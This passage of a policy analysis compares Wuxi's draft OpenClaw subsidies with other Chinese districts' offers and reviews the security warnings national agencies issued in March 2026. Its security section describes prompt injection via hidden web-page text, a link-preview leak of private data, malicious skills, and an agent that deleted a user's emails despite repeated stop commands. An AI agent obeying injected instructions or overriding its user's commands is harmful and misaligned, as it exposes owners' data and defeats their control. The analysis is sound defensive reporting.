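If officials also recognised her as an outstanding contributor and paid the whole living subsidy in the first year, the totals would rise to 248,000 and 193,000 yuan. But they might spread the living subsidy over several years.

That is useful money for one person, but it is far below both 5 million yuan and her own ceiling, which would be 1.02 million yuan with the living subsidy, plus the office. To collect the maximum for computing, labelling and data, she would have to run up 900,000 yuan of bills in a year, which a founder working alone is unlikely to do or be able to afford.

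Her agent's tokens would cost about 42,000 yuan a year extra, assuming fifty tasks a day at the cheaper *ShellBench* rate, and she would probably have to pay for them herself. A subsidy based on actual spending normally arrives after the spending, so in the half-refund case she would first pay 110,000 yuan for computing, labelling and data, then wait to get 55,000 back.

The free office seems more valuable to founders who spend less on technology. Qu Chang, who runs a young company in the zone's Magic Cube Space, makes cultural products with 3D printers. In 紫牛新闻's *注册怎么办？融资怎么搞？技术怎么护？无锡发布人工智能OPC企业便利化服务指引* (2026), a report on services for Wuxi's one-person companies, she said that joining the community had brought her a rent reduction and more contacts with suppliers and customers. She was living mainly on her own money and expected to need more when she began mass production, which nothing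 in the March draft would pay for. She found it hardest to handle everything alone, including how to protect her designs and avoid infringing other people's.

### A factory's purchase of 3 million yuan

A factory might spend 3 million yuan on agent technology, such as a system that reads inspection results, traces faults to a machine and schedules the repair. If the zone chose the system as a demonstration project, the factory would get back 20%, or 600,000 yuan, reducing its cost to 2.4 million yuan.

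The subsidy is 20% of the purchase, up to 2 million yuan, so the cap applies to purchases above 10 million yuan. A factory that spent 15 million yuan would get 2 million, about 13% of its bill.

A factory could not be sure of getting the subsidy, because the zone planned to choose typical applications through a yearly contest and factories that weren't chosen would get nothing. A cautious finance director who put the chances at one in four would value the offer at 150,000 yuan, or 5% of the system's price. That is unlikely to decide whether a factory buys the system, but it might persuade one that was going to buy anyway to serve as a demonstration project and let officials bring visitors round.

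The measure's one real strength is that the factory still pays at least 80% of the bill. This gives it a strong reason to check that the system works, and officials don't have to guess which technology is worth having. Xinhua mentions no minimum company contribution for the 5 million yuan award, so the award as described lacks this check.

As worded, the subsidy covers what a company spends on buying technology and products. A factory that had its own engineers adapt OpenClaw, which is free, would have little to claim for, even if the result was better. It also works against cheap suppliers. If the founder in the first example offered to do the job for 200,000 yuan, the factory would get 40,000 yuan for choosing her and 600,000 yuan for choosing the 3 million yuan system. She would still be much cheaper after the subsidy, at 160,000 yuan against 2.4 million, so a sensible buyer who trusted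 her product would pick it. But the officials choosing demonstration projects may well prefer the bigger and more impressive installation.

Price may not be the main obstacle for factories, and a 20% refund would not give them staff who know how to run the system. Fang, though very enthusiastic about OpenClaw, wrote that most traditional companies were waiting to see because they lacked skilled people, faced technical difficulties and had weak digital foundations.

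### What the published terms leave open

Xinhua's summary gives no total budget for the measures, no criteria for choosing demonstration projects and no closing date for comments. Cang, Zhang and CnTechPost don't give these details either, though the full draft may include some of them.

The budget matters most in judging the size of Wuxi's plan, and without knowing it, nobody could tell in March whether the plan was large or small. The caps limit what one recipient can get, but not how many recipients the zone can afford. If a hundred companies each claimed the full computing subsidy, the zone would owe 30 million yuan a year. Ten full breakthrough awards would cost another 50 million. The zone could also fulfill the draft's promises by paying only one award of each kind.

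Several important terms have no published definition. Xinhua doesn't explain how the zone would recognise a "high-growth" company, an "outstanding" contributor or a breakthrough in a "key" technology. Officials would presumably settle this in the application rules. Until they did, a founder deciding whether to move to Wuxi could count on very little. Even the free office is offered for "up to" three years, so the term could be shorter.

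It is also unclear whether a company could collect several awards for the same work. Longgang's draft would give a recipient only the higher of two overlapping awards, but Xinhua's summary of the Wuxi measures includes no such rule. Without one, a big manufacturer could in theory collect 8.5 million yuan for what might be a single programme of work: 5 million for a new inspection robot, 2 million for installing the technology it had bought, 1 million for leading a lab and 500,000 for a filed model. The zone would probably have added a rule against this before paying anyone.

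### Why the largest sums are for industry

The proposed subsidies favour industry because the zone has a large manufacturing sector. According to Wuxi High-Tech Zone's *2025年产业人才实训学院暑期班招生简章* (2025), a brochure for a summer training course, the zone's larger industrial companies produced more than 660 billion yuan of goods in 2024. The Internet of Things cluster produced over 300 billion yuan of output, integrated circuits over 170 billion and intelligent equipment over 150 billion. Information software also passed 100 billion, so the zone isn't short of programmers, but their most likely local customers are factories.

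The potential savings are attractive to officials. If agents saved local factories 0.1% of that output, the gain would be 660 million yuan a year, enough to cover 132 of the top awards. One-person companies selling design work or online courses could not plausibly bring in as much so soon. It is uncertain whether agents could deliver the saving. Their mistakes could also be more disruptive in a factory than in office work, since an agent that misreads a sensor could stop a production line.

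The main doubt about the draft is whether the people it was meant to attract could win the large sums. A robot project needs hardware, a place to test it, mechanical engineers and usually a factory willing to tolerate failures. AI tools can write much of the software, but they don't build or repair the hardware. Qiu Yun, who runs an industrial accelerator in Wuxi, told 紫牛新闻 that one-person company projects usually consist of one or two people and need advice from outside professionals. She was talking about help with intellectual property, which is much easier to handle than building a robot.

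The caps on the three expressly industrial awards, for models, breakthroughs and labs, total 6.5 million yuan, more than six times the most a founder could receive (1.02 million). Most of the companies able to win these awards would be established firms with staff and a research budget, and some of those would have done the work without a subsidy.

Officials could fairly reply that a solo founder doesn't need 5 million yuan. A free office and help with computing may be enough to get her through the first year, and after that she needs customers. If the large awards persuade factories to try agents, some of them will need someone to connect OpenClaw to an old inspection system, and a nearby founder is well placed to get the contract. Together with the factory testing that the zone had already planned to encourage, the large awards and the help for solo founders could support each other.

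That depends on factories choosing to hire very small suppliers, and big companies often prefer not to. A supplier's only employee can fall ill, lose interest or take a job at Tencent, leaving nobody to maintain the system. The zone could have dealt with this by reserving part of each large award for one-person companies, or by paying factories a higher rate when they bought from one. Xinhua's summary contains neither provision.

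## 10 to 22 March 2026: national security alerts and the security conditions in the Wuxi draft

### The draft's security clauses

The Wuxi draft would require cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw to apply least privilege and keep the agent out of sensitive data directories, meaning folders that hold things like passwords or customer records. It also calls for regular security drills and for certification that a deployment is adapted to local requirements. The draft suggests exploring an AI compliance service centre. Baptista reports in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* that the centre would focus on issues such as cross-border data transfers and intellectual property.

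The two duties on cloud platforms are the most concrete of these, but somebody would have to decide which directories count as sensitive. A platform can easily block the folder where a computer stores its passwords, but it cannot detect that a folder of gear photographs comes from a customer who wants to keep a new gearbox secret.

The certification clause is harder to judge because "local requirements" could mean security rules or compatibility with Chinese chips and operating systems. A deployment could pass a compatibility test and still have its control port open to the internet.

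The draft commits the zone only to exploring a compliance centre, but this might be the most useful idea for a small company. If a founder's agent runs on an American model, much of what it reads goes abroad, and Chinese law restricts the export of some kinds of data. A founder working alone is unlikely to know what the limits are.

A subsidy policy also gives the zone little power to punish anyone. It would presumably enforce the clauses by withholding the subsidy from platforms that ignored them, and a large cloud company might not care much about losing 1 million yuan.

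### CNCERT's alert of 10 March

On the evening after the draft came out, China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued an alert on OpenClaw. According to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026), CNCERT called the default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily gain full control of the system. CNCERT also noted that the major domestic cloud platforms all offered one-click deployment. Users who install the agent this way may never look at its security settings.

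CNCERT described four dangers: prompt injection, mistaken actions, malicious skills and flaws in OpenClaw's own code. The least-privilege clause in the Wuxi draft would do the most to limit the damage.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent is likely to read. Suppose the owner of the parts business asks OpenClaw to check a price on a supplier's website, and an attacker has added a line to the page, too faint for a person to notice, asking for the passwords on the computer. OpenClaw sends the model the page along with the owner's request, and the model cannot reliably determine which instructions to follow. If it follows the attacker's, it returns a tool call, and OpenClaw carries it out. CNCERT warned that users could lose their system keys this way.

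Barring the agent from sensitive directories would help, since it can't send a password file that it can't open. But it would still follow the injected text, using whatever else it can reach. Much of that is outside any directory, such as the owner's emails and calendar, which are in online accounts that the agent opens with her login.

Least privilege covers accounts as well as folders. An agent that can read its owner's mail but not send any can't forward it to a stranger, but it may still be able to leak it another way. The Hacker News (2026) describes a method that researchers at PromptArmor, an AI security company, found in February. An attacker gets the agent to reply to its owner with a link to the attacker's site that contains private information in the web address. When a chat app such as Telegram fetches a preview of the link, it sends that information to the site before the owner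 has clicked on anything. The agent needs only the ability to reply to its owner. Turning off link previews would prevent this leak, but a platform could satisfy both of Wuxi's duties without doing so.

Cybersecurity experts cited in ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, say OpenClaw is vulnerable to data theft because it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these features would prevent this kind of theft, but an agent that answers mail needs all three. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* concludes that leaks and unintended actions affect all such systems, so the Wuxi zone would face the same problem with any open-source agent that replaced OpenClaw.

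### Mistaken actions

CNCERT also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete important information. In the best-known case, Meta safety specialist Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails in February. Willison (2026) reproduces her account that she had only asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. The agent lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the conversation. Her screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6.01 and 6.03 pm while it carried on.

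Accounts differ on how many emails she lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a keep list, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

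A ban on sensitive directories would not have protected Yue's mail, which was in an online account. Least privilege would have saved all of it, because she only wanted suggestions, and an agent can make those with permission just to read mail. The rule helps less when an owner wants messages deleted, because the agent then needs permission to delete mail and could delete the wrong messages.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued guidelines on 11 March that covered those cases. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes them as "six dos and six don'ts". According to a translation by GMT8 Press, the ministry recommended a second confirmation or a person's approval before the agent deletes files, sends out data or changes system settings. Yue had also asked for confirmation, but in a message to the model, which could be lost when OpenClaw compressed the conversation.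 A check in the program itself would still work after that, but the reported Wuxi clauses don't include one.

Even an agent that remembers its instructions makes mistakes, and they add up over a long job. Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the system gets all 20 steps right only about 36% of the time. Asking a person to approve the steps that can't be undone would catch the worst errors, as long as the person reads each request before approving it.

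### Malicious skills and software flaws

According to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026), CNCERT warned that some skills could steal keys, or install a backdoor and make the computer part of a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Giving the agent only the permissions it needs (least privilege) limits what such a skill can take but doesn't stop anyone from installing one.

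The reported clauses include no check on skills. A cloud platform could add one by offering only skills it had examined. The ministry's guidelines contain a simpler rule for users, who should refuse any skill that requires them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script (a file of commands for the computer) or enter a password.

CNCERT advised users to turn off automatic updates for skills but to keep OpenClaw itself up to date. OpenClaw's updates repair known flaws, but the author of a harmless skill can add malicious code to a later version after the user has checked the first one.

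WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security centre, describes a flaw that let malicious websites hijack a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. It affected every version before 2026.1.29. That version number suggests a release in late January, so anyone who had updated by March was safe from the flaw, though no such update fixes prompt injection.

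Cloud platforms have an advantage in fixing software flaws because they can update thousands of agents at once, and regular security drills could show whether they install updates promptly. Least privilege is less dependable against such flaws, because an attacker may be able to bypass a limit if the program enforcing it is flawed.

### Agents open to the internet

On 13 March a cybersecurity centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that OpenClaw's default settings allowed access from any external address and did not authenticate remote users. It added that the software might store chat records and access keys in plain text.

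*China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) cites monitoring data from the time of that warning, which showed more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. Jiangsu, Wuxi's province, was among the places where numbers were surging. The worldwide figure is consistent with Qi An Xin's count from the same day.

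*Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) cites a developer's social media post about a friend who exposed his browser to the internet through a remote desktop while using OpenClaw to write code. According to the post, fraudulent charges nearly used up the friend's credit card limit a few days later. The story is second-hand and doesn't prove that the exposed desktop led to the charges.

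The public security centre told users to run OpenClaw only on local networks, use strong authentication and let the agent execute only commands on an approved list. The reported Wuxi clauses don't mention internet exposure, though a competent cloud platform would check for it.

### Agents outside the cloud platforms

The Wuxi draft requires cloud platforms to apply least privilege and block directories. A founder in Wuxi who runs OpenClaw on her own laptop has no platform to do either for her. Clauses like these would not have protected Yue, because her agent ran on her own Mac mini.

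Certification might apply to such a founder if the zone required it of everyone who received money, but the reported terms don't require that. She could apparently take a rent-free office and run the agent with every safeguard off. The zone could easily have fixed this by requiring a security check for the free office.

The subsidy for free installation may protect these founders more than the security clauses do. Criminals had put fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub that stole users' information, and The Hacker News reports that one of them became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search for people searching for the Windows version. A founder who gets help from a legitimate platform avoids the fake installers, and the engineer who installs OpenClaw can also turn on the safety settings.

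Factories that run agents on their own servers would also fall outside the platform duties. On 13 March, GMT8 Press' *National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center* (2026) reported that the centre of that name had issued a notice about OpenClaw in industry. The centre warned that an attacker who took over an agent could get into industrial computers and the company could lose control of production. It recommended stricter permissions, isolation between networks and prompt repairs. A factory could follow this advice by letting the agent read inspection results and propose a repair, without connecting it to the equipment that runs the line.

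This is probably the most serious gap in Wuxi's clauses, because the zone was offering its largest sums for industrial projects.

### The notices to state bodies and banks

On 11 March Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The fuller text in ThePrint shows that the notices varied. Several organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Certain employees also could not install OpenClaw on personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices required only prior approval.

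Reuters cited two sources of its own the same day. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other said their government agency had advised staff against installing the software but had not banned it outright.

The notices were private and went to particular employers, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters described a rule for private companies or the general public. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore goes too far. Some state bodies were willing to let people use the software with precautions. In *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a security checklist for OpenClaw and similar agents, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences asks users to turn on authentication and run the agent under a restricted account.

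The notices may have changed little for banks. Banking professionals told Liao and Chen that banks already strictly restricted such tools on their internal networks, although some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for research and reports. CNCERT had named finance and energy as sectors in which a breach could expose trade secrets or paralyse entire business systems.

### Selling to state customers

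The effect on a company in the Wuxi zone would depend on what it sold. A founder who uses OpenClaw to write code or answer her mail can still sell the finished software to a state-owned factory, because the factory doesn't have to install the agent. An agent built on OpenClaw is much harder to sell, because the buyer's staff may need approval from their superiors before they can try it, and a manager has little reason to seek that approval for a one-person supplier. The zone could end up paying a founder's rent while she develops a product that some of the country's largest customers can't install.

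Reuters wrote that it was unclear whether the restrictions would affect local subsidies or end government use of OpenClaw. At least one local government, Shenzhen's Futian district, was already using a localised version, DinTal Claw, which it had launched the weekend before the notices became public. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) praised the tool's efficiency two days after the notices became public.

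State customers may therefore accept an adapted agent from a supplier they trust while refusing the original. That would make Wuxi's certification more valuable, since a founder could show it to a cautious buyer, but a high-tech zone can't make a national bank or ministry recognise it.

### The guidelines of 22 March

On Sunday 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China released joint guidelines for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that individuals were advised to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. They were also advised not to install it on their everyday work computers or run it with administrator rights. The guidelines advised cloud providers to assess and strengthen server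 security, build in safeguards and protect their data and supply chains. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) adds that companies and developers received their own lists of good practices.

MLex's *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention* (2026) interpreted the document as a step from risk warnings to a broader governance effort. The document still only made recommendations, but the Wuxi zone could have given them some force locally by making them a condition of its subsidies.

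A solo founder would struggle to follow the guidelines in full. She could rent a cheap cloud server to keep the agent off her work computer, but under the guidelines, individuals also shouldn't store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw, and an inbox usually contains plenty of it. Without access to her email, the agent couldn't answer customers or chase invoices, which is much of the work that was supposed to make a one-person company possible. She would have to limit it to jobs such as coding and market research, or accept more risk than the guidelines allow.

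### Whether Beijing and the localities disagreed

Some observers thought the national authorities were trying to restrain what local governments were encouraging. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) makes the point in its title. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily fast, but that adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was still outpacing them. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher cited in Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), likewise said innovation was moving far faster than regulation. If Schaefer and Jiang are right, districts such as Wuxi's were promoting an industry before Beijing had worked out how to control it.

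*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, instead describes the subsidies and warnings as "issued in tandem". On this reading, local governments promoted the technology while national bodies set the limits.

The content of the warnings mostly supports Cheng. CNCERT and the ministries explained how to run OpenClaw more safely, and there are no reports that they asked any district to withdraw its offers. The industry ministry drew up its guidelines with companies that supply agents, and its advice on least privilege and sensitive directories matches the duties Wuxi had proposed two days earlier. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to begin trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March, which it would have had little reason to do if Beijing had wanted to stop the use of agents.

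Some support for OpenClaw also came from the national level. On the day the ministry issued its guidelines, the National Supercomputing Internet, a computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, according to Caixin Global.

There is also no evidence that anyone planned the division. More likely, each office was doing its usual job, with the zones competing for companies and the security agencies warning about insecure software. Other governments also combine encouragement with warnings. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published in May, acknowledges real productivity benefits and serious risks in the same sentence.

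Government bodies disagreed about whether to use agents in their own work. Longgang was proposing rewards for e-government projects, and Futian had built an OpenClaw agent for its civil servants, while other agencies were telling their staff not to install the software.

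## 7 to 25 March 2026: the incentives other local governments offered

Shenzhen's Longgang district released its draft incentives on Saturday 7 March, two days before Wuxi, and at least six more places had made similar offers by 16 March. TrendForce's *Everyone Raising a Lobster* (2026) describes Shenzhen, Wuxi and Changshu as leading and Nanjing and Hangzhou as following. Zhang dates the Longgang and Wuxi measures to the same Monday, but Caixin and TrendForce give 7 March for Longgang.

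### Longgang's ten measures

Huawei is based in Longgang District. Under the district government's official text, the measures would apply for three years from a date left blank. The heading of the second measure appears twice in a row, which suggests that someone wrote the document in a hurry.

For an ordinary company, the best offer is the voucher for "OpenClaw digital employees". A company that bought an agent system would get back up to 40% of the project's total cost, capped at 2 million yuan a year. Unlike Wuxi's subsidy, which covers only what a company buys, the voucher offers the same terms to a company that builds its own system, so a factory whose engineers adapted OpenClaw could apparently claim for the work.

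Longgang would also pay developers up to 2 million yuan for contributing key code to a leading international open-source community, publishing skills for Longgang's main industries, or building an application that works with robots and similar devices. Anyone, including companies in Wuxi, could use the open-source code for free, so the district presumably hoped to benefit by keeping the programmers. The draft doesn't define "key" code, and officials would need some way to tell important contributions from trivial corrections.

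The draft contains two awards for demonstration projects. One would refund 30% of the cost of an innovative OpenClaw application in fields such as manufacturing, medicine and e-government, up to 1 million yuan. The other would refund up to 50% of the cost of a project that leads its industry, up to 4 million yuan, whether or not it uses OpenClaw. The draft excludes projects built with government money from the larger award but not from the smaller one.

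Some of the other offers are narrower than their English descriptions suggest. The Longgang District government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* lists a 30% subsidy for using large models among the benefits for solo start-ups. The Chinese text restricts this subsidy to companies that use leading Chinese models to produce content such as images and video. The programmer in the earlier example, who is building an agent to track defective parts, probably couldn't claim it for her tokens.

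In Longgang she would get half-price data labelling, two months of free accommodation and a cheaper office for up to 18 months. She would also get three months of free computing if she joined a recognised one-person company community. On the same assumptions as before, the labelling discount would save her 20,000 yuan and the free computing about 15,000. Together that is less than the 73,000 to 128,000 yuan of help she might receive in Wuxi, before any living subsidy. Longgang would also pay graduates up to 100,000 yuan to move their household registration there, though presumably only those with doctorates would get the top rate.

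The district would also pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device sold with the AI software ready to use. Teams could win up to 500,000 yuan at its hackathons and start-up competitions. Operators of communities for one-person companies could receive up to 4 million yuan a year, far more than the district would spend on most of the individual founders there.

The largest sum in the draft is 10 million yuan in equity investment for young one-person companies with strong technology. Longgang's funds would buy shares in these companies, so this isn't an ordinary subsidy.

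Longgang's draft has no security clause, only compliance advice for companies selling abroad. The omission is hard to excuse, because the industry ministry had warned about badly configured copies of OpenClaw a month earlier. The district also kept promoting OpenClaw after CNCERT's alert. On 14 March it held an "OpenClaw conference" with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for visitors, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*, first published by Nikkei Asia.

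### Changshu and Hefei

Changshu, a smaller city that Suzhou administers, announced 13 draft measures on the evening of 9 March, hours after Wuxi. The city would offer up to 6 million yuan in "comprehensive support" to one-person companies that win a place in a government talent programme, according to GMT8 Press' *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan* (2026). The published summaries don't specify how much of this would be cash.

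*OpenClaw AI mania in China* attributes 6 million yuan "for selected OPC projects" to Wuxi. The amount and the condition both match Changshu's offer, so the attribution to Wuxi is probably a mistake.

According to Xinhua's digest of the local drafts, platforms that install OpenClaw for free and train people to use it could receive up to 3 million yuan, three times Wuxi's limit. New founders would get 30 days of free office space, accommodation and meals, plus help with the train fare from Shanghai. The city was evidently trying to attract people who worked in Shanghai and might want somewhere cheaper. It offered those who stayed up to 1,500 yuan a month towards rent and up to 2 million yuan towards buying a home.

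Changshu was the only one of these places to propose a check on skills, the add-ons that worried CNCERT. It would support companies that certify skills as secure and compatible with the systems they run on. Wuxi's draft has no such check. Changshu would pay the certifiers partly according to how many certificates they handle in a year, though it said it would also consider quality. Payment by volume gives certifiers a reason to work fast, and a malicious skill can look harmless on a quick reading.

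Hefei's high-tech zone followed on 10 March with 15 measures. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is home to iFlytek. The zone has more than 1,500 AI companies, according to People's Daily Online's article on the city's AI industry, *合肥“智”变向未来* (2026). Xinhua lists the zone's plan as a draft for comment. The plan's title mentions one-person companies but not OpenClaw.

Reports differ on what Hefei's offer of up to 10 million yuan covered. Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* describes it as total support for a project, including computing vouchers and data subsidies. People's Daily Online gives 10 million yuan as the limit for computing vouchers alone, with another 2 million for using models and 1 million for training text. *一级市场投资人寻找中国版“龙虾”* (Investors look for a Chinese "lobster"; Wang and Hao, 2026) gives the same three figures, under which a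 company could in theory hold 13 million yuan of vouchers. People's Daily Online also mentions start-up funds of up to 10 million yuan for one-person companies founded by "high-level talent".

Hefei also planned to let developers test agents in public services, including healthcare. The timing was odd because state bodies elsewhere were receiving notices not to install OpenClaw. A test on invented patient records would carry little risk, but the summaries contain no details of what data the agents would access and no mention of a security clause.

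### Nanjing, Hangzhou, Changzhou and Shanghai

Two districts of Nanjing had made offers by 11 March. In Qixia, a company that used OpenClaw or a similar tool to develop something for local industry could get back 20% of its research and development costs, up to 1 million yuan a project. GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026) adds that Qixia would subsidise fees for using leading Chinese models. A solo founder in Wuxi would probably have to pay those fees herself. Wang and Hao also mention a service in Qixia to answer questions about data rules and the safe use of data, similar to the compliance centre that Wuxi was considering.

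Jiangning's offer, the "Lobster Six Rules", came from a start-up community in one of its development zones. Its main subsidy is a voucher covering up to 30% of a company's spending on AI computing, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. Jiangning seems to have repackaged a subsidy that its companies could already claim. Nanjing's funding guide for 2025, *2025年度南京市工业和信息化发展专项资金项目（第三批）申报指南*, offers the voucher at the same rate and with the same limit to companies anywhere in the city, under contracts dating back to May 2024.

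Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district set up a special fund of 50 million yuan and offered 100 units of housing. A community in Changzhou, which like Wuxi is in Jiangsu province, set up a fund of 100 million yuan for one-person companies, offering up to 10 million yuan to each. Wang and Hao reported both funds in an article on 16 March but didn't say when they were announced.

Shanghai held a competition for developers instead of offering a list of subsidies. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* describes events, help for new companies and introductions to investors. Cheng, the Sinolytics consultant, wrote on 25 March that neither Shanghai nor Beijing had issued incentives specifically for OpenClaw. The competition therefore differed in kind from the local drafts, although Caixin's report groups Shanghai with Shenzhen and Wuxi.

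Qianhai, another part of Shenzhen, offered one-person teams up to three months' free use of a platform that includes OpenClaw deployment. Its measures, *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, are undated, so it isn't clear whether Qianhai issued them in March.

### The offers compared

| Place | Date in March | Status | Largest reported sum for one recipient | What it is | Security clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 | Draft | 10 million yuan | Equity investment | None |
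| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 | Draft | 5 million yuan | "Support" for technical breakthroughs | Least privilege, blocked directories, drills and certification |
| Changshu | 9 | Draft | 6 million yuan | Mixed package for projects in talent programmes | Certification of skills |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 | Draft | 10 million yuan | Computing vouchers; separately, start-up funds | None reported |
| Qixia, Nanjing | By 11 | Draft, according to Cheng | 1 million yuan | Refund of research costs | Advice on data rules |
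| Jiangning, Nanjing | By 11 | Announced by a start-up community | 2 million yuan a year | Computing vouchers | None reported |
| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | By 16 | Draft, according to Cheng | Not reported | Fund of 50 million yuan in total | None reported |
| Changzhou | By 16 | Announced by a start-up community | 10 million yuan | Fund of 100 million yuan in total | None reported |
| Shanghai | By 9 | Competition | Not reported | Prizes and introductions to investors | None reported |

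The sums in the fourth column can't be ranked, because a yuan is worth a different amount to a founder as equity, as a voucher or as a grant.

Longgang offered its 10 million yuan as an equity investment. Gordon describes the money as grants, which makes the district look much more generous than it was. If Longgang invested 10 million yuan in a company worth 40 million after the investment, the district's fund would own a quarter of it, whereas a grant would leave the existing owners' shares unchanged. The most Longgang would give a company outright is 4 million yuan, which is less than Wuxi's 5 million if Wuxi's "support" turns out to be a grant.

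Hefei's vouchers would only reduce a company's computing bill, and the reports don't give the share they would cover. If it were 30%, as in Nanjing, a company would have to buy more than 33 million yuan of computing to use the full 10 million yuan in vouchers. At that rate, a founder who spends 60,000 yuan a year on computing would save 18,000 yuan.

Hefei's vouchers would mostly suit companies that train large models, and the money would go to whoever sells them computing. Wang Xuehui, a partner at a seed fund for Tsinghua University alumni, told Wang and Hao that cloud companies were probably the best investment in the OpenClaw boom. He compared them to people selling shovels in a gold rush.

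### A firm that spends 5 million yuan

The incentives are easiest to compare between places that would refund part of the same purchase, for example if a manufacturer spent 5 million yuan on agent systems in one year.

| Place | Main condition | Rate and limit | What the firm would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | It buys or builds the system | Up to 40%, at most 2 million yuan a year | Up to 2 million yuan |
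| Wuxi | It buys the system and officials select the project | 20%, at most 2 million yuan | 1 million yuan, or nothing |
| Changshu | The project serves manufacturers | Up to 30%, at most 1 million yuan a year | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Qixia | The money is for research that leads to a working application | 20%, at most 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan if all of it counts as research |

Longgang's maximum offer is twice Wuxi's and doesn't depend on winning a contest. At the one-in-four odds used earlier, Wuxi's offer would be worth an average of 250,000 yuan, an eighth of Longgang's maximum.

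Longgang's offer compares best on a purchase of 5 million yuan, where its 40% subsidy reaches the 2 million limit. On a purchase of 10 million yuan, both places would pay at most 2 million. But Longgang's limit is annual, so if the district allowed a firm to spread the purchase over two years, the firm might collect 4 million there.

The Longgang firm might also apply for a demonstration award. The larger award could be worth up to 2.5 million yuan on the same 5 million of spending. The firm probably couldn't combine that award with the other support, although Longgang's rule against overlapping awards comes at the end of the measure on competition prizes and might apply only to those prizes.

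A factory in Wuxi won't move to Shenzhen, more than 1,000 kilometres away, for an extra million yuan, so refunds on agent systems go largely to firms already in the district. The people the localities could realistically take from one another were programmers and founders, who can move with a laptop. For them, the free office and the flat probably mattered more than a 40% refund.

### Sinolytics's figure of 20 million yuan

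Cheng writes at the start of the article that the districts committed up to 20 million yuan "per entity", and Sinolytics repeats the number in its one-page *Radar 225*. Nothing else in the article supports that number, and the largest sums Cheng names for particular places are 10 million yuan in Hefei and 10 million yuan of equity in Longgang.

Five of the limits in Longgang's draft, plus the 10 million yuan of equity, add up to exactly Sinolytics's figure of 20 million. The five limits are 2 million for technical contributions, 2 million for agent systems, 1 million for OpenClaw demonstrations, 1 million for model fees and 4 million for industry-leading projects. Sinolytics doesn't explain how it reached its figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

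If that is the source, a company was unlikely to receive close to the total. It would have to write important open-source code, produce AI content, win two demonstration contests and sell a stake to the district's funds. It would also have to spend nearly 20 million yuan on qualifying projects and model fees to collect the 8 million yuan that depends on spending. If only one figure is quoted, 10 million yuan is much safer, as long as the reader knows that in Longgang this money is an investment in exchange for shares.

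### Why they moved within days of each other

Local governments could offer OpenClaw incentives quickly partly because they could add them to existing subsidies and policies already in progress. Longgang was carrying out a Shenzhen plan for one-person companies, Wuxi had opened its community in December, and Jiangning reused a city subsidy. Hefei's first one-person company community had opened on 10 February.

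The local governments also seem to have copied each other's wording. Xinhua's version of the Changshu draft has the same phrase for "dedicated OpenClaw data services" as Longgang's text, and nearly the same sentence about giving new companies computing and basic technical help. It also shares a line with Wuxi's draft about using "various open-source tools" to develop industrial models, although those two drafts came out on the same day. Officials in the two cities may have used a common template or seen each other's drafts early. Chinese policy documents share a lot of stock language in any case.

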